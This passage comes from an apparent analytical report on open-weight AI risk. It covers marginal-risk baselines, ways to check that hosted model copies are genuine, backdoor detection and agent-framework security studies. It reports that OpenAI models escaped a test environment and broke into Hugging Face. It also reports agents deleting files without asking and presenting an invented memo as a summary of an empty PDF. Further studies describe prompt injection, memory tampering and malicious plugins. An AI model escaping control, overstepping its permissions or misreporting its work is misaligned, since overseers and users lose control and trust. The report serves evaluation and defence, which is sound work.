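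Monitoring has limits too, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe. People often have legitimate reasons to look for software flaws, so a provider has to guess the purpose of a request. Large open models also take hardware and skill to run, so an unskilled attacker might do better with a jailbroken closed model.

The premise is much stronger when the existing alternative is another open-weight model of equal ability. Even then, Williams and colleagues say, it holds only if the attacker knows about the alternative, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to be met because models have different strengths.

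All of this concerns an attacker who needs only one good model, but accidents work differently. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post that attacks the idea as an excuse, gives the example of a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Suppose nine other laboratories are just as careless and their accidents are independent. The tenth laboratory's marginal risk is still 0.99^9 × 1%, or about 0.91 percentage points a month, which is almost as large as the 1 point it would add if the others didn't exist.

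The post is right that other people's recklessness is no excuse in a case like this, but a correct calculation of marginal risk leads to the same conclusion. The argument for release works only where one model can substitute for another. It doesn't cover bad medical advice, for example, which Williams and colleagues expect to do more harm as more people use models that give it.

### Which baseline

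Evaluators and developers use at least four baselines. Under Amazon's 2025 safety policy, the test is whether a model helps with dangerous weapons or hacking more than other public research or tools such as internet search would. Irregular compared Kimi K3 with an older open model. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed models that had their filters off. In its safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI used closed models with their public filters on as the baseline.

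The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about a release. Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models, so by that comparison it seemed to add little. But it beat GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking the month before, on both The Last Ones and ExploitBench, so it was a clear advance in what anyone could download. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is the better guide to the effect of publishing the weights, because without Kimi K3, an attacker who had to give up on the closed models would have been left with something like GLM-5.2.

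Recent models look riskier when they are compared with search engines, though this was not always true of earlier models. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly increase access to information for biological attacks compared with the internet alone. Such a comparison measures how much AI has changed the overall danger, but it is little help in judging what one more release adds when many capable open models are already available.

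### Ten acceptable releases

Suppose every developer follows the same rule, that a new open model may exceed the best existing one by at most d. If c₀ is the capability of the best open model today, the rule permits c₀ + d after one release, c₀ + 2d after two and

c₀ + 10d

after ten. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase.

On CAISI's capability scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If each release scores 40 points above the previous best open model, it multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which is hard to distinguish from noise on a small benchmark. Ten such releases multiply the odds by ten. If today's best open model solves a task 5% of the time, the tenth release would solve it about 34% of the time. Harm may rise less evenly. If an attack works only when the model completes every stage, nearly all of the added harm might come with the tenth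 release.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with every available model for the same reason, since some widely available models are already dangerous and poorly safeguarded. One careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone else. After DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash, Moonshot could release a model much better than its own Kimi K3 without raising the best open-weight score on the hacking test.

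A fixed baseline limits how much risk can build up through a series of small increases. If no open model may exceed today's best by more than 100 points, the third successive 40-point increase breaks the limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. However, withholding a model that exceeds a fixed limit doesn't remove the risk from models already released. It seems best to report both how much the danger has grown since the fixed baseline and how much this release would change it.

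Williams and colleagues reviewed company policies in October 2025 and found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some form. Meta's framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Under a literal reading, if two open models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who falls ill after breathing asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts hold all of them liable.

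In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raise a related objection to OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss. They call existing models a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

### Whether defenses keep pace

The best reply to the ratchet is that defenses can improve between releases. If each release adds d to expected harm (now measured in harm rather than benchmark points) and better defenses remove r before the next one, ten releases change the total by 10(d − r). The total falls if r is larger than d. Tse and colleagues build this into their thresholds, so the same model could be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable later if society has become better at absorbing the harm. They add that open models can themselves speed up defense.

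Nobody has measured r well enough to settle the question. Results from The Last Ones can't settle it, because the simulated network has no active defenders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Nathan Lambert reads reports of overstretched security teams as a sign of "the system working", because people are hurrying to patch. He also expects the exponential rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. The number of known flaws doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because it also rises when defenders find and fix more of them.

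More useful evidence would be four dates for each serious flaw: when somebody found it, when a fix came out, when most users had installed the fix, and when the first attack occurred. If attacks increasingly came after most users were protected, even as open models improved, that would support the reply. Researchers could also run an experiment in which attackers and defenders on the same simulated network both use the old open model and then the new one, to see whether the attackers succeed more or less often.

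A finding about marginal risk in hacking would not carry over to biology. A software company can send out a fix in a day, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a defense would take years at best. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn against taking comfort from the absence of a catastrophe so far, since models are improving and the harm might come before any clear warning.

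### What defenders gain

An assessment of marginal risk should also count the benefits to defenders, compared with what they could do using tools already available. The most discussed example comes from Hugging Face, which an autonomous AI agent broke into in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

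Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says the intruder was a pair of OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment. The attack in this case therefore came from a closed developer's models, and an open model helped with the defense.

The marginal benefit of GLM-5.2 depends on what Hugging Face would have done without it. An older open model might have handled the log. A closed provider might have lifted its filters for a verified victim, though that would have taken some hours. Hugging Face reports neither comparison, and it says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The benefit was real, but the difference between hours and days is probably the most that this one release contributed.

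Filters on closed models make an open model more valuable to attackers, and they also made one valuable to Hugging Face. If the filters didn't work, an open model would add little for either. Anyone who counts the filters when estimating the danger of a release also has to count them when estimating its benefits.

A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging US policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on July 24. The list soon grew to more than 70, and by August 2 it had 235, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent teams will find more flaws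 than one developer, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. Both sides have a financial interest. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

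Neither side estimates the net effect. The letter's case is strongest for software, where more people looking for flaws can mean more fixes, and Hugging Face's experience supports part of it. The case is weakest on what happens after release. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that in October two of the letter's signatories, Microsoft and NVIDIA, warned businesses that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

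They also disagree about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw. With open weights, evidence of harm would come too late to stop that release, although it could still lead to stricter requirements for the next one.

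## Whether the model in use is the model that was tested

CAISI tested its own copy of GLM-5.2, but most people use another copy, such as one on a hosted service, a compressed file or a fine-tuned derivative. An evaluator's results apply to such a copy only if something links it to the tested model.

Three checks can help link the model in use to the model that was tested. A cryptographic hash shows whether two files are identical. A statistical test compares the answers of two services to see whether they behave alike. A provenance method infers which model a derivative came from. A stranger's 4-bit conversion of GLM-5.2 would fail the hash check and might pass the statistical test, and the provenance method should trace it to GLM-5.2. None of these results would show whether the conversion refuses the same requests as the original.

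### Identical files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If an evaluator publishes the hashes of the tested files, anyone can confirm that a download matches them. Comparing hashes from before and after July 2 would also show whether Z.ai's changes to the GLM-5.2 repositories that day affected the weights.

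The reference hash must come from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Z.ai's 16-bit and 8-bit versions have unrelated hashes, so a hash can't distinguish a careful conversion from an abliterated copy.

The same weights can behave differently depending on the software that prepares the prompt and reads the output. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, while the published weights on vLLM made 218. The software left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, garbled some earlier messages, and rejected tool calls with slightly unusual labels.

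Correcting the configuration and prompt template raised the count to about 1,000 without changing the weights. More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model tried to use tools it had not been given. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. Evaluators should therefore publish hashes of the template and configuration files too.

### Comparing a hosted copy with the original

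A hosted service gives the user no file to hash, only answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with those of a reference copy that the auditor trusts. Let p and p′ be two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ two answers from the service, and k the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. The distance between the two sources is

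D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where E is the average over many answers. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers match across the sources as often as within each, and D is zero apart from chance. To allow for chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates D. A real value larger than 95% of the shuffled ones counts as a difference at the 5% level.

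In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a quantized or watermarked model about three times in four. It usually detected a lightly fine-tuned model too, but it was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, and no single test cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's copies failed every test, and one was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose copies all passed. The researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

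A difference does not always mean worse performance. On a coding test, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. A difference can also appear when the provider is honest, because many services add their own instructions before the user's message, which changes the wording of the answers without changing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran models with added instructions. Gao's test wrongly reported a substitution in 67% of cases, and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) did so in 53%.

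Wang and colleagues look at a model's actions instead of its wording. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. This test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When instructions were added, it gave false alarms in 7% of cases, but that figure is rough because they tested only five models that way.

### Providers who cheat some of the time

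A provider could save money by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model. In a sample of 200 answers, about 180 would then be genuine. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each word of the service's answer is to it. If sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ the surprise the model would expect there and σₜ² its variance, the whole answer scores

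z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

The auditor first adjusts for any shift common to all the scores, because legitimate differences in settings tend to cause one. The auditor then counts the answers with a z-score above 3, because a substitute model tends to produce a few extreme answers.

TokenRhythm's test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. With 200 requests, a tenth of them diverted to another model, its power (the chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. Older tests had no power against 10% substitution once TokenRhythm had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. TokenRhythm was comparing its own method with rival tests it had adapted, but it seems right that an auditor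 who tolerates more honest variation will detect fewer substitutions.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to cheat, in which the provider recognizes well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by using new prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

Quantized copies are also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Gao's test had power below 20% on the smaller models, far lower than Gao and colleagues had found. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) concludes that detection depends on both the model and the questions. An auditor should therefore first try the test on a known quantized copy of the same model, because a pass means very little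 if the test misses that copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes more generally that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify the service.

### Forty one-word answers

Identifying which model a service runs is a different task from testing whether two services differ. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. When an unknown service answers the same prompts, the auditor picks the model most likely to have given those answers. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

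Parikh then tested 96 hosted copies of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Of the 96 copies, 92 matched the model they were listed as. The audit cost $7.20.

| Claimed model | Closest match | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | A different company's model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Probably the claimed model with its reasoning turned off |
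| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved: a newer release, or the claimed one with added text |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B, then Grok 4.5 | Unresolved |

The evidence on the Llama copy is strong because two other findings support the one-word answers. When asked what model it was, the service usually answered Gemma. It also charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three messages, the same counts as Gemma services, while genuine Llama services charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official 8-bit release but did not address the token counts. By October 20 the service had disappeared from OpenRouter.

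Parikh also compared each copy with other providers' copies of the same model. Of the 22 that stood out as different, 18 still matched the claimed model. Such differences matter for safety because a copy can be recognizably Llama and still have altered instructions, lower precision or weaker safeguards. An abliterated copy, for example, would probably name the same smells and poets as the original.

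The method can identify only models it has profiled, so it labels an unknown model as its nearest relative among them. A provider who knows the questions could evade the test by sending them to the genuine model. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret but has not tested that defense.

### How many questions an accuracy test needs

Many users simply run a benchmark on the hosted copy and compare the score with the published one. Suppose the original answers 90% of questions correctly and the hosted copy 87%. If the two services answer independent sets of n questions, the number each needs is

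n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 1,770.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With 300 questions per service, the chance of detecting this drop is about 21%, so a benchmark of a few hundred questions will usually miss it.

Asking both services the same questions helps, because the auditor can ignore those that both get right or both get wrong. If the original alone is right on 4% of questions and the hosted copy alone on 1%, about 430 questions are enough to detect the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies this method, known as McNemar's test, to a model with partly quantized calculations. The test detected a fall in accuracy of just 0.79%. The probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference was about 1 in 59,000.

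Some differences between services are much larger. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and found a 12.5-point gap on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, which it attributes to faster 8-bit versions. About 130 questions per service would be enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 77.5%.

A copy of a model can keep its accuracy but lose its safeguards, as happened with the Llama-3 models that Dombrowski and colleagues studied. To find out whether a hosted copy still refuses harmful requests, an evaluator has to send it harmful requests.

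### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot has an interest in how other companies run its models because users may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it reported that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers. Its first verifier sends a provider the same tool-calling prompts that Moonshot used on its own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier then compares how each answer ended and what the tool call contained.

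One of its measures is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls that came at the right time, and recall is the share of the expected calls that the provider made. After the corrections described above, Kimi K2 on vLLM had a precision of 82%, a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 84%.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader version, released with Kimi K2.6. This version first checks that the provider enforces the correct settings, then runs five benchmarks, each meant to expose particular faults.

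| Benchmark | What it checks | Score of Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | A five-minute check of image handling | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of varied images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Memory faults and quantization damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Timing and format of tool calls | Published separately |
| SWE-Bench | A complete coding task with an agent | None given |

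The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives providers early access so that they can find faults before users do, and it plans a public leaderboard.

Moonshot's six checks are useful for finding engineering mistakes, because a failed benchmark suggests where to look. They are less useful against deliberate cheating, because providers can recognize published tests. Moonshot also sells access to its models and uses its own service as the standard, so it is judging its competitors. None of the six checks measures refusals or other safeguards, so a provider could pass them all with an abliterated copy.

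### Proof from the provider

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed statement of what they are running. This in effect extends the hash check to a hosted service, because the hardware can confirm that it loaded the published weights. Users then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider.

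*IMMACULATE* (2026) instead builds on cryptographic proofs that a provider performed the right calculation. Such proofs have been slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving a single prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, which a cheating provider has no reason to give unless customers or regulators insist.

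### Tracing a derivative to its parent

When an uploader doesn't name the base model, an investigator can look for a fingerprint or a watermark to identify it. A fingerprint is a trait the base model has naturally, while a watermark is a signal its developer added on purpose.

The one-word answers Parikh collected from models can help identify a model. The company Writer has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. Among the models Parikh profiled, Palmyra's answers are closest to those of Qwen3 235B, and Qwen3 235B's are closest to Palmyra's. This suggests that Palmyra may be based on Qwen3 235B but doesn't prove it, because two models could also answer alike if one had trained on the other's output.

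Wang and colleagues found that tool preferences can survive fine-tuning. They looked at three Hermes models that share a training recipe but have different base models. Each Hermes model's choice of tools was closer to its base model's than to the other Hermes models'.

An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use the weights to determine whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct how models descend from one another. Tracing descent is still difficult for merged models, which have several parents, and for distilled models, which are trained on an older model's answers and may share none of its weights. An uploader can also deliberately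 disguise a model.

Watermarks can be unusual responses to particular inputs or faint patterns spread across the weights. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks in a model's output can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, all common changes to open models. Tse and colleagues add that people can deliberately remove labeling mechanisms. Finding a watermark is therefore useful evidence of a model's origin, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the model came from elsewhere.

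A developer could also try to prove how a model was trained, for example that the training data excluded certain material. Cryptographers have methods for this, but Casper and colleagues consider them far too computationally demanding for models with billions of weights.

### Thousands of variants

Even a lineage test that takes little compute for one pair of models takes a lot across a whole repository. The roughly 8,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face alone form about 32 million pairs. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of new uploads may arrive each day, and that sites like Hugging Face struggle to find models that break the sites' rules. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would also wrongly flag about 400 out of 8,000 models it should clear.

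Nobody can spend weeks on each variant, as CAISI did on GLM-5.2. A sensible procedure would remove exact duplicates by hash, group the remaining variants by lineage, run a short refusal test on each variant, and save full evaluations for the most downloaded or most worrying. The evaluator can use lineage to identify which earlier results are relevant, but still needs the short test because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

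### Hidden behavior

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that open models are more exposed to backdoors because many people often handle the same model, and any of them could add one.

An evaluator who has the original model can compare the weights and see which layers differ and by how much. But researchers can't determine from the weights what a large model will do with every possible input, and they can't test every input either. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁰ different sequences of eight tokens.

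*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are backdoors no practical test can detect. Its first result covers evaluators who can only send inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient test will find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the clean one.

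Their second result covers evaluators who have all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models, mainly ones trained by a method called random Fourier features. It also assumes that a mathematical problem related to lattices is hard to solve. The proof therefore rules out an efficient inspection method that works on every model, but leaves open whether someone with the weights could detect backdoors in large language models.

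Both results concern an evaluator who doesn't have the clean version. If someone tampers with a published model, a hash will show that the file has changed, even if nobody can tell what the change does. But a hash doesn't help if the original developer planted the backdoor.

Some detection methods work on language models under favorable conditions. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models deliberately trained with backdoors, which made them misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity scored prompts that led to misbehavior higher than safe ones more than 99% of the time. It works only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a running model than to clearing one before release. Researchers had created these backdoors, and one designed to evade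 such a classifier might be much harder to catch.

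## Testing an agent framework together with its model

A model can behave differently inside OpenClaw than it did in CAISI's tests, even when a company has confirmed by hash that it has the exact weights CAISI tested. CAISI's hijacking test gave GLM-5.2 a set of simulated office tools, whereas OpenClaw gives a model memory, skills and access to the user's own machine. An evaluator has to test the model and the framework together to learn how the agent behaves.

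### Changing one part at a time

An agent's attack success rate depends on at least four things. Write it as A(m, f, s, k), where m is the model, f is the framework and its version, s is the set-up of tools, permissions and skills, and k is the set of tasks. To find out how much the framework matters, an evaluator keeps the other three fixed and changes only f:

framework effect = A(m, f₂, s, k) − A(m, f₁, s, k).

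The same subtraction with two different models gives the effect of the model. Keeping s fixed is hard because frameworks come with their own tools and permission systems, and some lack features that others have.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in three frameworks, using the same 406 attack tasks for each of the 15 combinations. NemoClaw is OpenClaw with some separation between the central process and the one that runs tools. SeClaw is a slimmed-down OpenClaw with extra security measures. Software, rather than a person or another model, determined whether each attack had succeeded. To detect credential theft, for example, it searched replies, outgoing messages, logs and other outputs for fake passwords the researchers had planted. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

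| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |

With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, the rate is 69.7%. Replacing only the model, with Opus 4.6, lowers it to 21.9%, and so does replacing only the framework, with SeClaw. Each change alone removes 47.8 points, but both together remove only 48.8, leaving a rate of 20.9%. The effect of a framework therefore holds only for the model it was measured with, and an evaluator needs at least some tests in which both parts differ. If Niu's grid also included four permission settings, it would have 60 combinations, and testing them all would take more than 24,000 runs.

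A security measure can protect one model and make another more vulnerable. In attacks that hide instructions in a document, SeClaw cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 61% to 26% but raised it against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues think the cause is SeClaw's stricter format for tool calls. Gemini left credentials out of free-form messages but filled them in when the format had a field for them.

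Some of SeClaw's advantage comes from not loading plugins that are bundled with skills, which also means its users lose the legitimate ones. Plugins are pieces of code that run inside the framework's central process, and OpenClaw and NemoClaw can load them. Malicious plugins succeeded every time in those two frameworks, whichever model was running, and never in SeClaw. The attack bypasses the model completely, so no test of a model alone could have found it.

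### OpenClaw and KimiClaw with the same model

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenClaw with five commercial products derived from it. The researchers wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories, drawing on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. Most of the tests involved asking the agent to do something that would help an attacker, and the researchers counted how often it complied.

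Tencent's QClaw carried out 113 of the 205 (55%), Z.ai's AutoClaw 102 (50%), Moonshot's KimiClaw 84 (41%), Volcano Engine's ArkClaw 61 (30%) and MiniMax's MaxClaw 33 (16%). These totals are weak evidence about the frameworks, because the models differed too. For example, QClaw ran Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw ran GLM-4.6V. Two comparisons change only one named part, either the model or the framework. The researchers ran OpenClaw with two models, and they also ran one of those models, Kimi K2.5, in KimiClaw. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

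| Category | Cases | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 14 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Resource development | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Initial access | 11 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Execution | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Persistence | 20 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Privilege escalation | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defense evasion | 28 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Credential access | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
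| Discovery | 29 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Lateral movement | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Collection | 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Exfiltration | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Impact | 15 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |

With Kimi K2.5, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the network) succeeded in 1 of 12 cases in OpenClaw (8.33%) and 8 of 12 in KimiClaw (66.67%). With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 1.5% to 35% and from 39% to 86%, but they don't overlap. If the two systems had the same underlying success rate, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. However, lateral movement has the largest gap of the 13 categories, and the chance that at least one of 13 would show such a gap by luck is about 12%.

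The totals are better evidence. With the same model, KimiClaw's overall rate is 17 points higher than OpenClaw's, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 26 points if the cases are independent. KimiClaw did worse in ten categories and better in two. The difference between the two models in OpenClaw, 40 successes versus 50, could easily be due to chance.

Many of the successes are mild. Reconnaissance and discovery include things any administrator might do, such as displaying a machine's network settings. These two categories account for 34 of KimiClaw's 84 successes and 26 of OpenClaw's 50. Without them, KimiClaw's success rate is still higher, at 31% compared with 15% for OpenClaw.

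It is less clear that the framework causes the difference between KimiClaw and OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues point to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools, better continuity over many steps and looser controls, but they didn't vary any of these. KimiClaw is largely a bridge that passes requests from Moonshot's website to an OpenClaw Gateway, so the core software may be much the same in both. The version, the settings or the machine could explain the difference. Moonshot hosts KimiClaw in the cloud, and an agent has more chance to spread from a server that can reach other servers and already has the right programs installed than from an isolated computer.

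KimiClaw also has a filter that OpenClaw lacks. Moonshot's website blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a password file. The filter may be why KimiClaw did better on credential access and exfiltration. It can't explain why KimiClaw did worse on nearly everything else, and without it the gap might have been wider.

It's also unclear what counted as success. The paper doesn't say who judged it, and one of KimiClaw's examples of lateral movement is only an attempt to log in to other machines. An evaluator could settle most of this by installing OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 on the kind of server KimiClaw uses, matching the versions and permissions, and running the cases with the filter on and off.

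### Real accounts and sandboxes

Other studies differ widely in where they run the agent and what they count as a failure. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined complete records of what OpenClaw did on a real computer. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenClaw to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, then tested what happened when an attacker had altered its memory, its personality files or its skills. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hid hostile instructions in the workspace files, emails and web pages of invented offices. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the agents that agree to an attack are the same ones that carry it out.

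| Study | Environment | What counts as failure | Who or what judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Real computer without a sandbox; one model, 34 cases | Unsafe conduct anywhere in the record, including false claims of success | A small judge model, then people | 58.9% of cases safe |
| *Your Agent, Their Asset* | Live OpenClaw with Gmail and Stripe; four models, 12 scenarios | The agent does the harmful act without checking first | Outside evidence, such as the arrival of an email | Attacks succeed 10–37% of the time normally and 33–89% after tampering with stored files |
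| Wei and colleagues | A fresh sandbox for each test; five models, three frameworks, 120 cases | One of five harmful actions, such as leaking data or deleting files | Majority of three trials | 40–75% of attacks succeed in OpenClaw |
| Tian and colleagues | Text alone and, separately, a sandbox with files, email and databases; five models, 600 cases | Agreeing to the attack, evidence of harm, and actual harm in the sandbox, each scored separately | A judge model for the text, fixed software checks for the sandbox | 9–44% agree to the attack; 0.5–11% cause harm in the sandbox |

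The audit by Hu and colleagues is the only one of these that looks mainly at ordinary mistakes. When the user's instructions were ambiguous, OpenClaw never behaved safely. It guessed what the user meant, then deleted files or overwrote settings without asking. Given an empty PDF to summarize, it wrote a memo and presented it as based on the document. These findings show how agents fail, but 34 cases are too few to establish how often. The 95% interval around 58.9% runs from about 42% to 74%. Every run also used the model MiniMax M2.1, so the results don't show how many of the failures were caused by OpenClaw rather than the model.

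The judge model and the human reviewers agreed on all 34 cases, but the reviewers were checking the judge's verdicts and may have leaned toward accepting them.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* has the most convincing evidence of harm. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if its effect was confirmed, for example if the email reached the attacker's address or Stripe confirmed the refund. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 27% to between 85% and 89% after tampering, depending on which kind of file the attacker had altered. Against Opus 4.6, it rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%. The researchers attribute the weakness to how the agent is built. All four models became much more vulnerable, which fits that view, but all four ran in the same OpenClaw installation. Only a test in another framework could show whether a different design would do better.

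The study counts any request for confirmation as a successful defense. That is generous to the agent, since busy people often approve requests without reading them.

The researchers then tried telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its own memory and personality files. Attackers' changes got through 5% of the time instead of 87%. Legitimate updates, which had always gone through before, went through only 0.5% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. An evaluator who measured only attacks would have rated this defense highly without seeing that it also blocks most of the agent's learning.

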